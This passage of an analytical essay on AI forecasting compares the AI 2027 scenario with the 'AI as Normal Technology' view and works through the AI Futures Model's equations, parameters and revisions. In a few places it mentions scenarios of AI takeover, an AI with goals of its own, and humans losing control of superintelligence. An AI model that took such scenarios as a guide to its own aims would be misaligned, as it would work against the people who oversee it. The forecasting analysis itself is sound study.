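|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 2028 | 2030 |
| Thomas Larsen | 2031 | 2033 |
| Eli Lifland | 2031 | 2035 |

No one on the AI 2027 team had a median forecast of 2027, even when they published. But Lifland says the whole team saw 2027 as one of the most likely years for takeoff. One author might give 2027 a 25% chance while another gives it 14% and spreads much more probability over the 2030s, and 2027 could still be the most likely year for both. To write the story together, they only had to agree roughly on what would happen if takeoff came in 2027.

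The story also lagged behind the team's forecasts. Kokotajlo's median moved later while they were writing, but Lifland explains that moving takeoff to 2028, or making it twice as fast or slow, would have required a lot of rewriting, so they made few such changes. Because a long story is much harder to revise than a number, it may still reflect what its writers believed a year earlier.

### Detail and probability

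Every detail added to a story makes the whole story less probable, unless the detail is certain. The figures in the table are invented except for the last, which is within the 10–20% probability range that Lifland remembers giving to the AI's particular goals.

| Claim added to the story | Chance if everything above it happens | Chance of the whole story so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI automates coding by the end of 2027 | 50% | 50% |
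| Superintelligence follows within a year | 40% | 20% |
| China steals the leading model | 30% | 6% |
| A leaked memo leads to a vote on slowing down | 10% | 0.6% |
| The AI has the particular goals described | 15% | 0.09% |

The full story has a less than one in a thousand chance of happening, but its two-line outline has a 20% chance. Showing that the theft is unlikely therefore does very little to undermine the outline, because superintelligence could arrive without the theft.

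People often find a detailed story more probable than its outline. In July 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this on 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The second prediction cannot be more probable than the first, because relations are suspended every time it comes true. Yet the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.47% for the second prediction and 0.14% for the first. The invasion gave people a reason for the break in relations, which made it easier to imagine.

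In their best-known experiment, 142 students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about discrimination. When asked which was more probable, 85% chose "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" over "bank teller". Some may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was not a feminist. That explanation works less well for the analysts, because each saw only one version.

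*AI 2027* could affect its readers in the same way. A reader who had never seen how automated coding might lead to superintelligence could reasonably raise their probability after finding a path that seems to work, but the vividness of the leaked memo would not be a good reason to raise it.

Lifland gives two main reasons for writing in detail anyway. The first is that many people had said AI might take over but had not worked out what this would look like, and a concrete account gives critics something definite to reject. The second is that a concrete account reaches more people and feels more real to them than an abstract argument. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging. The first reason is good, but the second depends partly on the effect Tversky and Kahneman found.

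A story can also be too cautious. Lifland gives the example of a dramatic event with a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who chooses the more likely outcome each month will always leave it out, even though it has a 60% chance of happening at least once in 30 months. He thinks the team probably included too few surprises.

### The objection to forecasting by story

Narayanan and Kapoor object to scenario forecasting itself. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, they write that the *AI 2027* authors often ask them what the world will look like in 2027, and they answer that it will look much as it did in 2025. The *AI 2027* authors then ask about 2035 or 2045, and treat the lack of a concrete scenario as a weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such scenarios only make sense to people who already expect superintelligence. They think that people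 and institutions can still choose between very different futures, and that nobody can usefully describe what lies beyond the next stage of AI, just as someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could have prepared for factories but not for computers.

Stories need events, so it is hard to write a gripping one about gradual change, such as offices revising their procedures. The two endings of *AI 2027*, for example, differ on whether humans keep control, but both have superintelligence arriving within a few years. Readers may conclude that these endings cover the main possibilities, although neither allows for disappointing progress or a takeoff that lasts decades.

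Avoiding a story has drawbacks too, because a general account of how technology spreads is harder to check than a dated prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor partly address this in their original essay. They say they are describing what they see as the median outcome and have tried to make predictions that could show whether AI is behaving like a normal technology, but they give no probabilities. Even if both texts are taken as honest forecasts, they are not directly comparable, because "AI as Normal Technology" describes a median outcome and "AI 2027" describes something near a mode.

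### Why change might take decades

Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument is that AI methods, applications, and adoption proceed at different speeds. Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* further divide adoption into early use and the larger changes that follow.

| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | AI has to learn from failures in the real world |
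| Applications | An AI code editor | Customers expect products to work nearly every time |
| Early adoption | Individuals make simple apps with AI | People need time to learn new tools and habits |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Organisations and laws have to change |

Narayanan and Kapoor usually compare AI to electricity. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came after they redesigned their buildings and working methods, which took decades. Some institutions never make such changes. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost.

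Progress in methods also has a speed limit, which Cotra and Narayanan discuss in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*. Developers need to use a self-driving car or travel-booking agent in real situations before they can learn from its mistakes. That takes time, and people may not want it tested on them. The commentary *Lab vs. Life* treats this as the main contrast between *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence emerges in relative isolation inside a laboratory, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect each research advance to depend on what happened when people used the previous one.

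"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI's effects will be slow even if AI itself keeps improving quickly. Some readers warmed to this view after GPT-5 disappointed them in 2025, but Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the paper, told them they had misunderstood it. For the same reason, a new breakthrough should not count against the prediction.

Narayanan and Kapoor support this with figures on how people use AI. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users were using them on any given day. The share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. But the ChatGPT figure can also support the opposite view. They report that use of thinking models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, so one product change removed much of the barrier to using them.

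The AI Futures Project replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which disputes six claims from *AI as Normal Technology*, including that AI will diffuse slowly and face strict speed limits. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, by another critic, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies.

The electricity comparison is stronger if people have to change a lot before they can use AI. A motor cannot redesign a factory, but an AI that could join a company like a new employee, learn its procedures and suggest better ones would remove much of the delay. Laws and public distrust would still slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strong for today's tools but much weaker for an AI of that kind, which they do not expect soon.

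Some effects of AI could be fast even if economic change is slow. Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, acknowledged in May 2026 that an attacker can misuse AI without waiting for an organisation to adopt it. Their case for managing that danger is a separate argument, which depends on whether defenders can use AI at least as well as attackers.

### What the two groups share

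In July 2025, members of both groups attended a two-day workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington. They looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini then organised the joint statement, which appeared on 12 November.

The statement includes three important conditional claims that both groups accept:

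- Until strong AGI exists, AI will be a normal technology. Automating part of AI research will speed up the whole, but not dramatically, because the remaining parts will hold it back.
- If companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, the results will not be normal at all.
- If AI improves rapidly in secret, this will be dangerous and possibly catastrophic.

The *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* groups also agree that AI may outscore human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and that at the end of 2029 it may still fail at ordinary tasks such as booking a flight. Both thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the *AI 2027* group only barely agreed.

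| Question | *AI 2027* authors | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| Will strong AGI arrive within a decade? | More likely than not | They do not expect it |
| Can a company build it in the laboratory? | Yes, once AI automates AI research | No, it needs feedback from the real world |
| Would self-improving AI lead to superintelligence? | Yes, and rapidly | No, outside obstacles would remain |
| When will AI handle ordinary tasks reliably? | Probably within ten years | Probably much later |
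| Will people still outperform AI in many jobs? | Not once strong AGI exists | Yes, for at least 50 years |

The two groups disagree mostly about how likely each scenario is. Both can describe a world with strong AGI in 2033, for example, but they give it very different probabilities. Self-improving AI is an exception, because they disagree about what it would lead to. Persuading Narayanan and Kapoor that AI will soon automate AI research would therefore not be enough to make them expect superintelligence, though they say that self-improvement would make it more likely that their whole thesis is wrong.

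Some of the agreement is also less significant than it looks, because it largely follows from how the statement defines strong AGI. Under that definition, strong AGI matches top humans at learning, adapting and working independently. AI like that could switch to new tasks as it automated old ones, so anyone who accepted the definition would find it hard to call the result normal.

Narayanan and Kapoor warn against looking for a middle position, because combining two such different accounts of cause and effect can produce an incoherent one. That is a fair warning about writing a single scenario. A forecaster can still give a 30% probability to a world like *AI 2027* and 70% to a world like Narayanan and Kapoor's, because the forecaster expects one of the two worlds rather than a mixture.

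The two groups also agree on many policies, including independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. These would help in either scenario, so it hardly matters which one people think is more likely. Kapoor and Narayanan identify some policies for which it does matter, such as encouraging competition and the open release of models. They think these policies would make society more resilient if AI is a normal technology, but admit that they could make a superintelligence harder to control.

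### Grading the scenario

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) found that, overall, quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the pace predicted for 2025. If everything from mid-2025 onwards kept to that pace, automated coding would move from early 2027 to early 2028, and superintelligence from the end of 2027 to the spring of 2029. These dates are only a rough guide, because the scenario depends on progress speeding up later.

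The results behind the average varied widely. AI companies' revenue grew faster than in the scenario, but the estimate of how much AI was speeding up research had started too high. AI Futures Project explained that it had published before METR released a trial in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools. By late 2025, its estimate of the speed-up had only reached about the level it had originally assumed for early 2025. A commenter objected that most of the other evidence came from people's own impressions, which ranged from a 30% to a 700% speed-up among users of one model. The team replied that they also wished they had better estimates.

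In 2021, Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario about the years to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call its predictions about technology eerily accurate, but they say its predictions about social effects were mostly wrong in direction and that Kokotajlo conceded this. That result fits their view that technical progress is much easier to predict than what people will do with it, though one scenario by one writer is not much evidence.

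Most events since April 2025 provide little evidence for one view over the other. Both groups expected higher benchmark scores, so the likelihood ratio for those is close to 1. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* makes a similar point about Lifland and Mechanize, a company that Erdil co-founded. Forecasters can expect the same scores but have different timelines because they disagree about what high scores mean for real work. Average economic growth and unemployment below 5% also fit both views. The writer Derek Thompson, whose essay Kapoor and Narayanan discussed in May 2026, took these figures as signs that AI is so far a normal technology, but the *AI 2027* authors also expect an ordinary economy until shortly before strong AGI.

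One of the shared claims now looks less certain. In November 2025, both groups wrote that AI before strong AGI could not operate by itself for long periods. By May 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues were citing "mounting evidence" that AI agents could do so on certain kinds of task. Google had claimed that its agents built an operating system for $916 with no human corrections in the final run. The five researchers criticised Google for withholding the code and logs, but thought the experiment added to that evidence. An *AI 2027* author could see this as a sign that strong AGI is closer than expected, while Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that software is unusually easy for an AI to work on alone.

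METR's report that AI development at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed is more relevant, because it concerns the process that is supposed to cause takeoff. Lifland and colleagues moved their dates earlier in response. The implication for Narayanan and Kapoor is less clear, because they accepted that partial automation would speed up research but "not dramatically so", and nobody had said whether a doubling would count as dramatic.

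The next year or so should be more informative. In November 2026, the AI Futures forecasters gave TED-AI, which is close to strong AGI, a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. If their view implies 50% and Narayanan and Kapoor's implies 2% (an illustrative figure, since they give none), its arrival by then would favour *AI 2027* by a factor of 25, while its absence would favour Narayanan and Kapoor by a factor of about two. A reader who now trusts the two views equally would put 96% on *AI 2027* if TED-AI arrived and 34% if it didn't. Its absence would be much weaker evidence if governments or companies had deliberately held AI back, because the AI Futures forecast assumes that they won't.

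## The AI Futures Model: the same equations with different parameters

Kokotajlo and Lifland, who both helped write the scenario *AI 2027*, use the same mathematical model but disagree about timing. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates how AI could take over AI research and then improve itself. Each man enters his own estimates into the same equations, then adjusts the result by judgement. When the project released the model in December 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder was late 2029 and Lifland's was mid-2032.

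### The three stages

The model measures AI progress in effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by software efficiency. Companies raise software efficiency by doing research, and the model represents this with two equations:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

growth rate of software efficiency = research effort ÷ (software efficiency)^β

*Research taste* is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. *Experiment throughput* is how much experimental work a company completes, which depends on its coding labour and computing power. The exponent β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Higher effective compute improves AI's coding and research taste, which increases research effort and raises effective compute further.

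In the first stage, AI automates coding. The model starts from METR's *time horizon*, the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It extends the trend to estimate the date when AI can do tasks as long as those an automated coder would need to do. Slower growth in chips, money and staff would delay that date. AI help with the research would bring it forward, as would a trend in which each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last.

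The second stage, in which AI acquires research taste, begins with the automated coder and ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher, whose taste matches that of the best human researcher. AI replaces the researchers it outperforms, starting with the weakest, so a company's average taste rises slowly at first and faster once everyone relies on the AI's judgement. The stage is short if automated coding speeds up research a lot, if the automated coder already has good taste, or if that taste improves quickly.

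In the third stage, AI does all the research and improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence. Superintelligence here means an AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. In some simulations, AI goes from the Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence in months. In others, the acceleration fades, and superintelligence doesn't arrive until more computing power is available.

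### Data and guesses

The AI Futures Project says that only some of the parameters have a basis in data and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

| Input | Main basis |
|---|---|
| Current time horizon and its recent growth | METR's measurements |
| Future growth in computing power and staff | Past trends, plus judgement about when they will slow |
| How fast AI's research taste improves | How fast AI passed through the human range on other measures |
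| Time horizon an automated coder needs | Judgement |
| Whether each doubling of the horizon gets easier | A theoretical argument and judgement |
| Research speed with unlimited coding labour | Judgement, with a 90% interval from 2 to about 200 times |

To account for this uncertainty, the model runs many simulations, each using parameter values drawn at random from the ranges that Kokotajlo or Lifland has chosen, which produces a distribution of dates for each forecaster. But the data are thinnest for the second and third stages, which no company has reached yet. Kokotajlo thinks this is the best existing model of AI research automation, but he does not trust it much on timelines and trusts it even less on takeoff speed.

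### The ratio between doublings

Once AI does all the research, the speed of takeoff depends heavily on a ratio called *b*. Suppose AI makes software research progress 100 times as fast as people alone would. This speed-up then doubles to 200 times, and later to 400. The ratio *b* is the time each doubling takes divided by the time the previous one took. Doublings take longer and longer if *b* is above 1, but if it is below 1, they get shorter and progress accelerates without additional computing power.

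If the first doubling takes time *t*, then *n* doublings take *t* × (1 − *bⁿ*) ÷ (1 − *b*), as long as *b* is not 1. The table uses an assumed first doubling time of four months.

| *b* | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5 days | 13 months |
| 1 | 4 months | 40 months |
| 1.2 | 21 months | 104 months |

Ten doublings multiply the speed-up by about a thousand, and they take eight times as long when *b* is 1.2 as when it is 0.7. These figures leave out growth in compute. A company that keeps adding chips can run more experiments, so takeoff would be faster than the table shows. It can be fairly quick even when *b* is above 1.

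The model calculates *b* by comparing two effects of better software. With Lifland's median parameters in December, each doubling of software efficiency made further progress 24% harder, because β was 0.315 and 2 to the power 0.315 is 1.24. The same doubling improved AI's research taste by only 19%, because *m*, the exponent for taste, was 0.248. Taste therefore improved too slowly to offset the growing difficulty of research. The formula for *b* is 2 to the power (β ÷ *m* − 1), which gives about 1.2 with these numbers.

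That is the median case, but the range is wide. According to the AI Futures Project, 38% of runs with Lifland's parameters had a *b* below 1, and 17% had a *b* below 0.7, roughly the value in the model published with *AI 2027*. Lifland therefore thought runaway progress from better taste alone was plausible but less likely than not.

### Davidson and Houlden's method

Tom Davidson, who built the 2023 takeoff model, and his co-author Houlden had already studied whether AI could accelerate its own progress without additional hardware. According to the AI Futures Project, they relied mainly on trends in how much less computation AI needs to reach the same performance. Their central quantity is *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. If AI does all the research, at a speed proportional to its efficiency, progress speeds up when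 *r* is above 1, and *b* is 2 to the power (1 ÷ *r* − 1). An *r* of 2 gives a *b* of about 0.7, and an *r* of 0.8 gives about 1.2.

This method has the advantage that researchers have measured efficiency gains for years. But researchers were also getting more chips during that time, so it is hard to tell how much research effort would achieve by itself. Davidson and Houlden also measured progress at a fixed level of performance, then had to raise their estimate because better software lets AI do new things as well as do old things with less compute. The AI Futures Project objects that they convert everything into an equivalent number of parallel workers, which it considers a much less natural unit than research taste. Its own model can also include a company's growing supply of chips.

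The AI Futures Project expects better research taste to drive most of any software intelligence explosion, so it prefers to model it directly. That seems reasonable, since a million mediocre researchers may never think of the experiment that matters. But hardly anyone had measured AI's research taste when the model came out. By August 2026, preliminary results from P-Zero Research put Claude Opus 5 level with "expert humans" on research questions whose answers can be checked. This is useful evidence, though choosing what a laboratory should work on for the next year is harder to score.

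### Where Kokotajlo and Lifland differ

The table shows some of the estimates the two men disagree on, or used to, and the forecasts that followed. The dates and takeoff lengths are each man's own medians, which he reached by adjusting the model's output.

| | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of the time horizon, April 2026 | 4 months | 4.5 months |
| How fast AI's research taste improves ("taste slope"), August 2026 | 3 | 2.3, previously 2.1 |
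| Taste of a top researcher relative to a median one, August 2026 | 4 times | 4 times, previously 3.7 |
| Automated coder, winter 2025–26 | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 |
| TED-AI, January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| Time from automated coder to superintelligence, winter 2025–26 | 1.5 years | 2 years |

The taste slope strongly affects how long takeoff lasts. If the slope rose from Lifland's December value of 2.1 to Kokotajlo's 3 and every other parameter stayed at Lifland's values, the exponent for taste would rise in proportion, from 0.248 to about 0.35. That would lower *b* from 1.2 to about 0.93, and the ten doublings would take about 29 months instead of 104. This calculation is rough because the full model changes other things at the same time. But two people whose estimates of this hard-to-measure slope differ by less than 50% can reach opposite conclusions about whether software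 progress would run away.

Their forecasts also differ more for later stages of takeoff. In January 2026, their medians were about two and a half years apart for the automated coder and four years apart for TED-AI. So more than half of their disagreement about TED-AI came from when they expected AI to automate coding, and the rest came from how quickly they expected it to improve afterwards.

### Adjustments outside the model

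With Lifland's parameters, the model's median for the automated coder was late 2030. He moved it to mid-2032, and moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085, mainly because the model might have undiscovered mistakes. He also suspected that AI companies would run short of good training data, which the model does not treat separately. He had made the same kind of adjustment in April 2025, moving the earlier model's date for a similar milestone from December 2028 to 2030, and he thinks his later date now looks better.

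Lifland adjusted takeoff in the other direction. He raised the chance that superintelligence would arrive within three years of the automated coder from the model's 43% to 60%, and the chance that it would arrive within one year from 26% to 30%. The model covers automating software research but not chip design, chip factories or the rest of the economy, and he expects automating those to speed up takeoff as well. He also thinks companies with abundant AI labour could turn to kinds of research that need fewer chips.

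These adjustments partly cancel out. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) puts Lifland's median for the automated coder about a year and a half later than the model's, and his median for TED-AI about a year and a half earlier. The model had TED-AI arriving in mid-2036, five or six years after the automated coder, while Lifland expected a gap of only two and a half years. Comparing only the TED-AI dates would suggest a small correction and hide how little he relied on the model for the speed of takeoff.

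Kokotajlo kept the model's median for the automated coder but widened the distribution on both sides. He gave a 9% chance of things "going crazy" by the end of 2026, and a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050. He had several reasons, which pointed in different directions:

- His intuition was that the automated coder could not be more than five years away, given how much had changed in the last five. Intuition had served him well in his 2021 scenario, but he thought the model was more likely to be right when the two clashed.
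- AI still learns less efficiently than people and does not go on learning from experience as they do. He thought these limits might be serious, though he had watched AI overcome many supposed limits in ten years.
- METR's trend had steepened since 2024. He suspected that companies had rapidly scaled up reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, and could not keep doing so at that rate.
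- If AI companies' revenue of about $20 billion kept growing 4.1 times a year, it would reach $100 trillion at the end of 2031, close to the size of the world economy. He gave this some weight but trusted it less than the model.
- He had private information that favoured earlier dates.

He added that he expected to move his forecast earlier within a few months, once more of that information was available. This is slightly odd, since a forecaster who expects to revise in a particular direction would normally make some of that revision immediately. He agreed with most of Lifland's reasoning on takeoff speed and moved some probability from slow takeoffs to fast ones.

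### Whether an early takeoff would be a fast one

In the AI Futures Model, simulations in which takeoff starts early also tend to have a fast takeoff. The AI Futures Project found that *b* was below the *AI 2027* model's value in 17% of all runs, but in 35% of the runs in which a "superhuman coder", a somewhat more demanding milestone than the automated coder, arrived in 2027. A forecaster who accepted the model and then saw this milestone reached in 2027 should roughly double their probability of such a low *b*.

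Part of the correlation follows from the equations. If AI labour is very useful in research, it speeds up progress both before and after full automation. Another part comes from the team's assumption that AI which improves quickly at coding will also improve quickly in research taste. Because this assumption is an input to the simulations, their results cannot be evidence for it.

Kokotajlo doubts the correlation between late and slow takeoffs. If the automated coder takes until 2040, companies will have built up vast amounts of computing power by then. The first method that works will also probably be inefficient, as first methods usually are, which would leave AI a lot of room to improve it. Both would make a late takeoff extremely fast. Cotra argues the opposite, because scarce chips and slow experiments hold research back at every stage. The direction of the correlation depends on why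 takeoff is late. Cotra's argument applies if the same obstacle lasts throughout, while Kokotajlo's applies if the delay comes from a missing idea, because chips pile up while researchers look for it.

### titotal's criticism of the earlier model

The model published with *AI 2027* in April 2025 was simpler. That June, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long criticism of it, mainly of the assumed shape of its growth curve. The model gave roughly 40% probability to a "superexponential" trend, in which each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before. It began with a horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of four and a half months.

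| Doublings | Time horizon | Time if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Time if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 256 hours | 45 months | 29 months |
| 20 | 262,000 hours | 90 months | 40 months |
| No limit | Infinite | Never | 45 months |

On the second curve, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. When a Reddit user reran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 billionths of a second instead of 15 minutes, the median date for the superhuman coder moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still in 2026. Forecasters could also disagree enormously about how long a horizon was necessary without changing the date much, because the horizon on this curve grows quickly from a month to a century.

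titotal found little reason to choose this curve over others. Two curves fitted METR's 11 data points almost equally well, but one reached an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. Even the runs labelled "exponential" accelerated, because the model separately assumed that AI was speeding up research. When titotal ran that part backwards, it implied a much larger speed-up since 2022 than the 3–30% that one of the model's own builders believed in. titotal also found that a graph the team had shared publicly did not come from the model. With so few data points, titotal argued, more parameters made the forecast look rigorous without making it more reliable.

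Kokotajlo and Lifland paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and agreed that their choice of curve was fairly arbitrary. They still thought the horizon would probably grow faster than exponentially at some point. If an AI that outperforms people at tasks of any length is possible, it would have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. They also thought going from hundred-year tasks to thousand-year tasks would probably be easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks.

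This is a good argument that the curve will eventually bend upwards, but it does not establish when, and the forecast depended on that timing. The AI Futures Model now lets users choose an exponential instead. Kokotajlo found that this choice moved his forecast for the automated coder from 2029 to 2034 with his other parameters unchanged, or to 2030 if he also used the faster doubling time of recent years.

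The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepted that the model had important limitations and a few outright errors. With Lifland's parameters, correcting the problems that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had found moved one version's median for the superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. The team still disagreed with most of the criticism, denied that the model was bad, and argued that judgement combined with a model is better than judgement alone. That may be true, but a correction of more than two years shows how much the first result could have misled a reader who treated it as a calculation instead of an elaborate opinion.

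METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) partly answers titotal's complaint about complexity. Its model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and makes deliberately conservative assumptions. The median date for automating more than 99% of AI research and development is late 2032, and in most runs research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. The forecast of extremely powerful AI in the 2030s therefore does not depend on the most disputed parts of the larger model. But METR based its model on the larger one and assumed that current trends in compute and algorithms continue, so it is not an independent check.

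### Why a new model mattered more than new data

Between April and December 2025, the forecast date for a superhuman coder under Lifland's median parameters moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes the change to four causes.

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it automates coding | 2 years |
| Slower expected growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
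| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | 1 year |
| New estimates for other parameters, mostly for the time horizon | 1 year |

Only about seven months of the five years came from the time horizon having grown more slowly than expected. Most of the rest came from changing how the model represents research. The old model assumed that if AI doubled the speed of software research, software would improve twice as fast permanently. In the new model, researchers use up the easier ideas sooner, so the gain in the rate of improvement fades. With Lifland's value of β and otherwise steady growth in research effort, a permanent doubling of effort eventually leaves software about nine times as efficient as it would have been, but improving no faster. The old model also had a bug in how it estimated the speed-up between 2025 and the superhuman coder.

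New data had less effect because eight months of measurements add only a few points to a trend, while an assumption about diminishing returns affects every simulated day up to the forecast date. Kokotajlo expected that over the following year, arguments about how to model takeoff would still matter more than evidence about the value of any parameter. Other researchers can therefore change these forecasts a good deal by finding a mistake in the equations, without collecting any data, and forecasters who use the same model will often change their minds together.

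### The 2026 updates

New data mattered more in 2026. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his to mid-2030. Both had previously used a doubling time of five and a half months for METR's horizon, and they shortened it because of METR's revised measurements and several new AI systems. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he cut the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. With four-month doublings, that change moves his forecast about six months earlier. Both forecasters' medians for TED-AI moved about a year and a half earlier, to around mid-2029 for Kokotajlo and mid-2033 for Lifland.

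In August, the AI Futures Project added two ways of estimating when the automated coder will arrive, because nobody knew what horizon such a system would need or whether any finite horizon would be enough. One uses the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the team prefers, uses *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the team assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially.

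Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in spring 2028. But the current uplift is uncertain. Starting from 4, the average in an April survey of Anthropic staff, would move the date to autumn 2027. Starting from 1.04, Kokotajlo's rough lower bound from a METR study, would move it to spring 2030.

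The growth rate is just as hard to estimate. Anthropic's surveys suggest that uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but the first figure is a median and the second a geometric mean, and programmers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. A commenter also argued that a company might not be able to lay off its programmers even if AI made them twenty times faster, because the AI might produce nothing without them. Unlike the simple extrapolation, the full model is designed to account for this by estimating what share of coding tasks AI can do alone.

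All three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo had guessed the inputs without working out the results, and became somewhat more confident when the results agreed. This is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasts, because the same people chose the inputs and the methods share the rest of the model. The team admitted that it might have unconsciously leaned towards its existing views, and that Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift method before he set his uplift parameters.

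The August version also made takeoff somewhat slower because it no longer let AI benefit from better algorithms immediately. Companies have to retrain a model before it can use many of them. After seeing P-Zero's early results, Lifland raised his taste slope, which made his forecast takeoff faster and moved him slightly towards Kokotajlo. If his other December values still held, his two changes to the taste parameters would lower *b* from 1.2 to about 1.07.

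Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecast in August, chose a taste slope of about 2.7, between the other two forecasters' values. His parameters gave a 70% chance of the automated coder by January 2030. He thought this was overconfident and lowered it to 60%. He also worried that the equations might omit research steps that have to happen one after another, so he gave a 25% chance that takeoff to TED-AI would last at least six months, however fast it was in the simulation.

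In August, the project estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. Its forecasts had shifted only slightly earlier since April.

### The gap between two wide distributions

The disagreement between Kokotajlo and Lifland is small compared with each forecaster's own uncertainty. In December 2025, their medians for the automated coder were two and a half years apart, but Lifland's 80% interval ran from mid-2027 to 2085. He gave a 10% chance by mid-2027 and 50% by mid-2032, which implies roughly 30% by late 2029, Kokotajlo's median. If an automated coder arrived by then, that would favour Kokotajlo's forecast by a factor of about 1.7, and if it did not, that would favour Lifland's by about 1.4, so an outsider could not learn much from either result about whom to trust.

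The two men's forecasts used to be much further apart. The AI Futures Project has collected their past median estimates of when AGI will arrive, some of them reconstructed from other statements.

| Date | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 | 31 years |
| Mid-2022 | 2029 | 2050 | 21 years |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | 11 years |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | 3 years |
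| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 | 4 years |

Nearly all of the movement was Lifland's. In 2021, he deliberately discounted short timelines because he thought people drawn to AI safety were likely to hold them. He shortened his own timelines after AI did far better on mathematics and knowledge tests than he had forecast, and later because early versions of the team's model gave earlier dates than he had expected. He also thinks that spending time around people with shorter timelines influenced him in 2024, so the convergence may have been partly social.

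A shared model may also hide some of the uncertainty. If the equations are wrong, both men's forecasts are wrong in the same direction, and comparing them won't reveal the error. For example, the team later estimated that the April 2025 model overstated how much AI would speed up research before it automated coding, which made the model's date for the superhuman coder about two years too early.

### Forecasts without a deliberate slowdown

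Since August 2026, the forecasts have assumed that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. They still include shortages of chips, money or data, because these limit companies even when nobody is trying to hold AI back. The AI Futures Project thinks these forecasts are more informative than ones that also depend on guesses about how likely governments are to act and how strongly.

A conditional forecast can be much higher than an unconditional one. Suppose a forecaster gives TED-AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2028 if nobody deliberately slows AI down and a 10% chance if somebody does, and thinks a slowdown is 30% likely. The overall chance is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10%, or 38%. Another forecaster could accept every parameter in the model but arrive at 26% because they think a slowdown is 60% likely.

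A forecast that assumes no slowdown is useful to a government deciding whether to slow AI down, because the government needs to know what would happen if it did nothing. A company planning for 2028 needs the overall chance, so it has to combine the forecast with its own probability of a slowdown.

The older forecasts are harder to interpret because only some of the forecasters were already assuming this condition. The team has not said which ones, so some of the earlier gap between Kokotajlo and Lifland may have arisen because they were answering different questions.

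## Three scenarios put to hundreds of forecasters

Kokotajlo and Lifland are close colleagues who built their model together. The Forecasting Research Institute has asked a much larger and more varied group of experts, superforecasters and members of the public to assign probabilities to a different set of scenarios. These are three short descriptions of AI at the end of 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. In February 2026 the median expert gave the rapid scenario a 20% probability. In a separate survey of the same scenarios at around the same time, the median was 10%.

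### The panel and its scenarios

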